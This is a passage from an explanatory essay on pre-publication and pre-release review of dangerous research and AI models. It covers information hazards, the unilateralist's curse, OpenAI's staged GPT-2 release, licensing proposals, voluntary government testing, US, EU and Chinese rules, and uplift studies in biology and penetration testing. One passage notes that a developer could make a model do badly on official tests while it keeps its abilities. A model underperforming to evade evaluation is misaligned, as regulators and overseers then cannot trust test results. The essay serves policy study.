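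It is also legally easier, because a government that declines to pay for an experiment does not stop anyone from speaking and so largely avoids the American rule against prior restraint. The government can also control publication by agreement. Under the 2026 policy, a grant's safety plan may require limits on sharing information, much as the National Science Foundation once made Adleman delay his cryptography results.

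Reviewers can sometimes recognize a dangerous experiment before it is done, despite the usual objection that nobody can predict what an experiment will find. The objection is true of some research, but Fouchier had applied for NIH money years earlier to investigate whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air, and a reviewer could have seen then that a positive result would be dangerous. Epstein makes the same point about the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the later policies, arguing that a rule meant to prevent a risky experiment has to apply before the result is known.

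Early reviewers, however, have less evidence and may refuse work that would have proved harmless or valuable. Reviews tied to grant conditions also don't cover research funded by other sources. In 2018 Canadian scientists published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. A drug company had funded the work, so American grant conditions did not apply. Epstein suggests that the health and agriculture departments could regulate private research in the United States by adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the select-agent list, although a court might find a definition based on expected properties too vague.

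Journals can review a paper regardless of who funded it, so they are still useful for catching unexpected dangers and for checking privately funded work. But authors can try another journal or post the paper online, and in the United States no official body has the power to decide the matter when an editor spots a danger. The 2026 policy applies nearly all its sanctions at the funding stage, where they are most likely to prevent harm. This leaves a dangerous paper from a private laboratory in much the same position as the H5N1 papers in 2011.

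## 2011–2022: When withholding reduces harm, and the first AI models held back

The reviewers of the H5N1 papers had no agreed way to judge when secrecy reduces harm. While governments argued over particular papers, a few philosophers and AI researchers looked for a general method. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back a language model for nine months as an experiment.

### Designs, ideas and attention

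The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists many kinds, of which three matter most for technical secrets. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop alone. Merely showing that something is possible can help, as it helped the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have many options, and learning which ones experts fear most helps them choose.

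An editor can cut data from a paper much more easily than withdraw an idea people have already heard. Trying to suppress information can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* drew attention in the same way.

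Bostrom did not try to estimate how often these hazards outweigh the benefits of information. He thought the best response in many cases was to do nothing, and he warned that secrecy rules have often served special interests.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning groups can release too much when each can release information alone, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named and modelled this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one publishes.

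If the ten vote instead and publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrongful release falls to about three in a million. A single laboratory deciding for everyone would be wrong 5% of the time, far worse than a vote but much better than 40%.

In the philosophers' model, each group estimates the true value V of a release with a random error. If there are N groups, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one group judges a harmful release to be good is 1 − F(−V)^N. When the release is harmful by one standard deviation of the error, a lone group has a 16% chance of misjudging it, but with four groups the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Groups that cannot communicate can still reduce the problem by each asking, before acting, what the release would be worth if every other group had a lower opinion of it.

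A vote helps much less if the groups make the same mistakes, as they may well do if they read the same papers and run the same tests. If all ten always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5% whether they voted or acted alone. A more realistic assumption is that there is a 4% chance of a mistake that misleads everyone, and that otherwise each group has about a 1% chance of making its own error. The groups would then wrongly release the discovery about 14% of the time if they acted alone, and 4% of the time if they voted. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the drop from 40% to almost zero when the groups' errors are independent.

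A single central reviewer also has nobody to correct its bias. A reviewer who wrongly approves dangerous work 40% of the time is no better than ten laboratories acting alone, and one who is too cautious can block useful work everywhere. Adding reviewers does not help if each has a veto. If a harmless paper needs approval from ten officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse. They add that if scientists everywhere defer to national law, the curse applies to countries instead, and the most permissive country decides. A government that reviews only its own laboratories cannot stop a more permissive country from allowing a release.

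Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that members of a group should be less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to a vote or to existing institutions. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers raises an obvious objection, since most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against it. The philosophers reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. The first reply makes the principle rather flexible, because what it recommends then depends on who gets a vote.

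Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He expected the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and put future AI in all three.

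### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A published result can help people prevent misuse as well as commit it. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. Many AI researchers took this practice as their model, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that it might not suit AI.

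Publication most helps attackers who can use a result but could not discover it themselves. Releasing a new scientific insight helps advanced groups, while releasing model weights helps people who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders benefit if they did not already know of the danger, a defence exists and they can distribute it easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Nuclear engineering does not, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker.

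Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it can exploit ordinary social habits. They cited criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. A synthetic-speech detector might help, but it could require monitoring people's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

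They concluded tentatively that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so a result that fails their test could still be worth publishing for its other benefits. Their reasoning also applies less well to AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can fix the flaws if they learn of them before attackers do. For this reason, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software.

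### What a delay is worth

Secrecy about a discovery usually lasts only until somebody else makes it. Suppose ten rival groups each have a steady 5% chance per year of rediscovering and publishing a result. Together they would do so at a rate of about 0.5 times a year. Dividing one by that rate gives an average delay of about two years from secrecy, with about a 39% chance that the delay is less than one year.

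Suppose also that attackers who have the result do $10 million of damage a year until defenders finish a countermeasure, which takes a year to build. Whether secrecy helps then depends on what the defenders know:

| Assumption | Damage if the laboratory publishes now | Damage if it keeps the result secret |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure is possible | $10 million a year, starting now | $10 million a year, starting two years later on average |
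| Defenders start when the result becomes public | $10 million | $10 million, two years later on average |
| Defenders get the result privately at once | $10 million | About $2 million |
| Attackers rediscover it unnoticed, and defenders take two years to realise | $10 million | $30 million |

If nobody tells the defenders, secrecy only postpones the damage, because attackers still have a year before the countermeasure is ready. If defenders get the result in confidence, they will probably finish in time, and the remaining $2 million reflects the chance that someone rediscovers the result before they do. But if attackers find the result and keep it quiet, secrecy triples the damage. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether defenders can use the delay. While differential cryptanalysis was secret, IBM could use the delay, but other cipher designers could not.

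The rate of rediscovery determines how much time defenders have. If others rediscover the result after an average of six months instead of two years, the expected damage after a private warning rises from about $2 million to nearly $6 million. Delay also deprives ordinary users of the result's benefits. Even if no countermeasure is possible, a two-year delay that prevents $20 million of damage does more harm than good if users lose $15 million a year, because it costs them $30 million in total. For a weapon that could kill millions, delay would probably prevent more harm than it caused.

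Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the likelihood that another scientist will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise each can use the others as an excuse to publish. This is sensible advice for a profession or a government setting a common rule. But a single laboratory whose rivals will publish anyway gains little by withholding its work, unless its restraint persuades them to wait too.

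Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, attributed disagreement among AI researchers partly to differing views on whether delay works and whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon. If such systems were coming soon, practising restraint might be worthwhile even on a model that did not need it.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

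On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

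OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss when to publish. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically, but did not ask them to approve releases.

The company then released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (essentially the model's weights) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. The company's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents the pauses as time to study risks and benefits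 as the models grew.

Others caught up quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it did not say at what size. Some of those able to release a large model chose to wait. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model designed to generate fake news for research, adopted staged releases of their own. Connor Leahy, a student who had built his own version, decided not to publish it. (In an *Addendum* he acknowledged that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made mistakes in testing it.)

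Soon after the August release, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported that the students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that secrecy was pointless because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Bostrom and colleagues had described this situation, in which several groups hold back and one does not. But nobody has shown that the students' release did any harm.

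Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners tested what the model could do. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

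When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also relied on a second Cornell survey, in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the August version's 6.72. That comparison left out the larger increase from the May version, which had scored 6.07. A developer who compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could approve a long series of small steps without ever judging their total effect.

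### What critics made of it

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to attract attention. The Gradient, an online magazine, published both a plea for OpenAI to release the model and an opposing essay, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

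Etzioni's complaint has some force. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and they also give the developer publicity. Free websites already offered similar tools. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, noted that anyone could use Grover online to write fake news on any subject.

Under the delay model, OpenAI gained about six months before someone else published a full-sized copy. Defenders used the time to build detectors and study propaganda, but they didn't produce a dependable countermeasure. The lack of known misuse suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, in which case the delay prevented little harm and denied researchers access for a few months. Replication has since become far cheaper. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch for $20, according to Willison (2024), *Reproducing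 GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

The people involved still disagree about the lesson. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, had defended the release as a precedent for when the stakes were higher. In 2024 he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and called policy "a ratchet" because governments seldom give power back. Willison reports that Clark still supported government monitoring. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", based on an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump.

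Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, rejected that account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden jumps. He worried that the company now required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay anything. The 2019 documents support his version of the history, since the reasons they give for the delay are the risk of misuse and the need to develop publication norms.

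### From staged release to hosted access

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its next model, GPT-3, through hosted access. This let the company monitor customers and charge them, which served both its safety and commercial interests. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is a good argument for limited release, because OpenAI would not have learned this if it had kept the model entirely private.

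Hosted access protects a model only while its weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

Developers also decided who received early access, so outside testers might fear losing it if they published unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead. The board would have widened outside scrutiny, but the report did not propose a government veto over releases.

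Companies have since applied the same kind of restraint to internal use of their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

None of these decisions was a prior restraint, because no government order or licensing rule stopped anyone from publishing. The First Amendment limits the government, and a company may keep its own work private for any reason, including profit. The company therefore owes the public no hearing, deadline or explanation, and it can reverse its decision at any time. It also cannot bind anyone else, so OpenAI could not stop the Brown students from publishing their copy. The legal position could change if officials coerced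 a company into withholding a model.

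## 2023–March 2026: Licences proposed for AI, voluntary testing adopted

OpenAI had decided by itself how to release GPT-2 and GPT-3, but in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale ...". Microsoft's president soon made a similar call, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent licensing body. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, backed a scheme of this kind.

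Congress passed none of these proposals. By March 2026, the American and British governments relied on tests that companies agreed to, while California and the European Union required disclosure. Among the leading AI powers, only China required companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

### What a licence would have required

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would review algorithms and approve them before deployment, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for licensing frontier models in particular. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, doubted that penalties after the event would be enough, because a developer may not notice a dangerous capability before release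 and cannot reliably prevent misuse afterwards.

Under their proposal, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. It would have to assess what dangerous things the model could do and how well people could control it, and let outside experts examine the model. The results would determine the form of release, from unrestricted access to none. The group also considered a second licence, for development, because thieves could steal the weights before release and a company might use a powerful model internally without selling it.

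They did not want licences for the models of 2023, which they thought too weak to justify the burden. They also acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in law.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company would have to apply before training any model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). Its application would describe the design and data, show that the data centre was secure, and predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. Officials would check those predictions as training went on, and could order a pause if the model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through.

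Meanwhile, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. If the finished model passed every test, the regulator would issue a certificate listing where the company could deploy it and what safeguards it had to maintain.

The plan's main weakness is that it has no list of measurable requirements like the one for aircraft. American rules, for example, require a two-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Salvador counted writing such a list for AI and finding reliable experiments among the five main obstacles. Because the company would bear the burden of proof, a regulator without good tests might have to refuse everything or accept weak evidence.

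Supporters replied that waiting for better evidence could mean waiting for a disaster. Congress did not require proof that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Mark and Scher point out that the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a mid-air collision in 1956, and argue that a first AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it.

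### The objections to licensing

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore licensing rules. They said governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but falling costs would force them to monitor ever smaller data centres. They cited Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 chips. They put the cost below $1 million. The hourly prices they quoted imply a cost of about $800,000 to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less.

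They concluded that licensing would keep a capability scarce for a few years at most. That is a good argument against trying to keep it scarce for ever, but a few years could be valuable if defenders used them to prepare. Falcon was also well behind the frontier. Salvador puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at around $100 million, so a rule limited to the most expensive models would have applied to only a handful of companies.

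Those companies might also have gained from the rule, because a licence costs a large firm relatively little and can keep smaller rivals out. Two of the most prominent calls for licensing came from OpenAI and its main investor. Kapoor and Narayanan called the lobbying an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggested subsidies to help small ones comply.

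Licensing would have been harder on developers of open models, because a licence might require them to monitor or withdraw a model, which nobody can do once its weights are published. Some supporters of licensing wanted to stop such publication. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told Congress that models above a certain size and capability should not be "freely shared around the world". Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, replied that much of what outsiders know about large models comes from open ones, so burdening open developers could leave the regulator less informed. They also suggested that controlling the materials for biological weapons might work better than controlling models, because libraries and search engines already provide relevant information.

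The proposals were vague about which models to cover. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that officials would struggle to apply terms such as "dangerous capabilities". Computing power is much easier to measure, but it becomes a less reliable guide to danger as methods improve. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If training methods become four times as efficient every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train can be matched about 20 months later using 10^25.

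*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) defended computing power as a first filter, provided that officials update the threshold regularly and also test capabilities. Later evidence supports these conditions. Kimi K2 was one of the best open models when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2025, but Moonshot's published figures imply that training it took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of Salvador's threshold.

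A developer could evade a capability threshold by adjusting a model to do badly on the official test while keeping its abilities. Guha and colleagues cite a similar case, in which the chip maker Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below an American export limit.

They also asked when an updated model would need a new licence. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, was experimenting with approving some future updates in advance. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of them unknown at release, while a device that reads X-rays has only one. The FDA's median review of an ordinary drug application took about ten months in 2018. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so newer models would often overtake a model during a review that long.

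Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, agreed that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if applied without changes. They stressed that the product is hard to define and that the uncertainty is too deep to express as probabilities. Judge Warren had faced the same uncertainty in the *Progressive* case, and a licensing agency would face it with every application.

### Reports and voluntary tests

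President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on their most powerful AI models, but they did not have to wait for a reply before releasing them. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of safety tests.

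The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The order probably produced few reports on finished models, since Salvador wrote in August 2024 that no existing model had crossed the main threshold. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reporting that September but never completed them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

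Voluntary testing lasted longer than the licence proposals. In November 2023 the British government launched the institute now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at a summit where leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had still not given it early access. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

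In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

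The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It also renegotiated the two existing agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do, whereas a test of the public version may measure only how often it refuses.

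If a test found problems, the institute could tell the company and suggest changes, but the announced terms gave it no power to delay the release. Because companies took part voluntarily, the arrangement avoided the problem of prior restraint and needed no new law. However, a company that disliked the findings could stop sharing its models, which gave the testers a reason not to criticize companies publicly.

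### A licence for exporting weights

The US government briefly adopted one licensing rule for AI models. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put the weights of some models under export control for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, although firms based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exemption for many destinations.

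The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download, just as export law had long exempted published information. A developer might therefore need a licence to store its weights in a foreign data centre, but not to publish them online. The rule also exempted unpublished models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little.

The exemption followed a deliberate policy. Biden's order had also told the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. The export rule addressed the government's main worry, which was that foreign rivals would steal or buy American models, but it did not prevent a developer from publicly releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

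Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. The administration said the framework would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law, but they would not have needed official approval before a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting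 that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection applies to it too. SB 53 differs mainly in requiring less of developers. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious incidents to the state.

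New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

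The Trump administration wanted a single national policy instead. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a December 2025 order that sought to counter state AI rules, and March 2026 recommendations to Congress. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

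Developers do not need permission to launch, but on 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal could work well for models that developers host, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

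| Law | Main duties in force from | What a large developer must do | Official power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | None; fines for violations |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None; fines for violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | None |
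| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce serious risks | Since August 2026, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### China's approval system

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. They cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots. Research and internal use are exempt. The company offering the service applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the application and pass it to the national office for a decision. A company that only builds an app on an approved model can use a simpler local registration.

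The applicant first tests its own service. A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The applicant must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

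Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that many of their questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, that the company had to ask its peers and guess what to change, and that the process took months. *Freedman v. Maryland* and later cases bar an American licensing scheme for speech from working this way.

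The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so the system can handle large numbers. Chinese companies have also produced many of the world's best open models, so approval before release has evidently not crippled the industry. But for most applicants, officials were checking for forbidden content, which is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The 2024 standard directed companies to pay attention to weapons and malicious software but set no pass mark for either.

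Reviewers have reason to be cautious, because they can expect trouble if they approve a chatbot that insults the leadership, while few people notice if a useful service arrives late. The standard appears designed to limit this caution, since it also caps refusals at 5% of a set of questions that a service ought to answer, including some about China's political system. Censorship is an open aim of the Chinese government, so its example is weak evidence of how a reviewer answerable to independent courts would behave. But Maryland's film censors also had little reason to worry about films they wrongly blocked.

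The approval requirement applies to the service but not to weights that a company posts for download. A Chinese developer may therefore have to make its chatbot refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but it can still publish weights that a user abroad can retrain to answer those questions or to help with much more dangerous tasks.

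## 2024–2026: What a test before release can show

Chinese officials test chatbots for forbidden answers, while British and American officials test the models that companies agree to share. The scientists who judged Morland's article and the H5N1 papers could read them, but nobody can yet tell everything a model can do by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers. Reviewers have to give the model tasks and see how it performs.

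People also keep changing what a model can do after its release, whereas a paper's contents are fixed once it is published. They connect the model to new tools, train it on specialised data or learn to ask it better questions, and any of these can bring out an ability that the testers never saw.

### Measuring uplift

A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still add little to what a library offers. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the sources they already have. They set two similar groups the same task, give both ordinary sources but only one the model, and compare the results. If 20% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or twofold. The ratio can mislead when hardly anyone succeeds without the model, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold but only 0.3 percentage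 points.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early biology trials, both from 2024, that detected no significant uplift. One had 15 teams and the other had 30 experts. In 2025 Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold uplift from its model Claude Opus 4. That result contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

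Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

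A trial in a real laboratory gave a much weaker result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices in the Boston area for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, without instruction from staff. Half could use the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

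That difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, but the trial doesn't show that they were useless either. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text.

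The two biology studies used models of similar age, so the gap between their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the judgement to notice a wrong answer, as well as the knowledge that written tests measure. A regulator relying only on written tests would have overestimated what these models could do for a novice in 2025. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both models and users have improved since then.

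The measured effect is larger in computer security, which needs no laboratory. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model. After eight hours on identical test networks, the people with the model averaged 65.95 and those without it averaged 26.75, although the highest individual score went to someone without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model reached the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

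The same model working alone scored 76, above the average for people using it, but never reached the internal network. Whether the human partner mattered therefore depends on the measure, and a reviewer who tested only the model could have drawn either conclusion. Uplift also isn't necessarily harmful, since penetration testers work for defenders. A regulator who blocked the model would take the advantage away from them as well as from criminals.

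### What official testers have published

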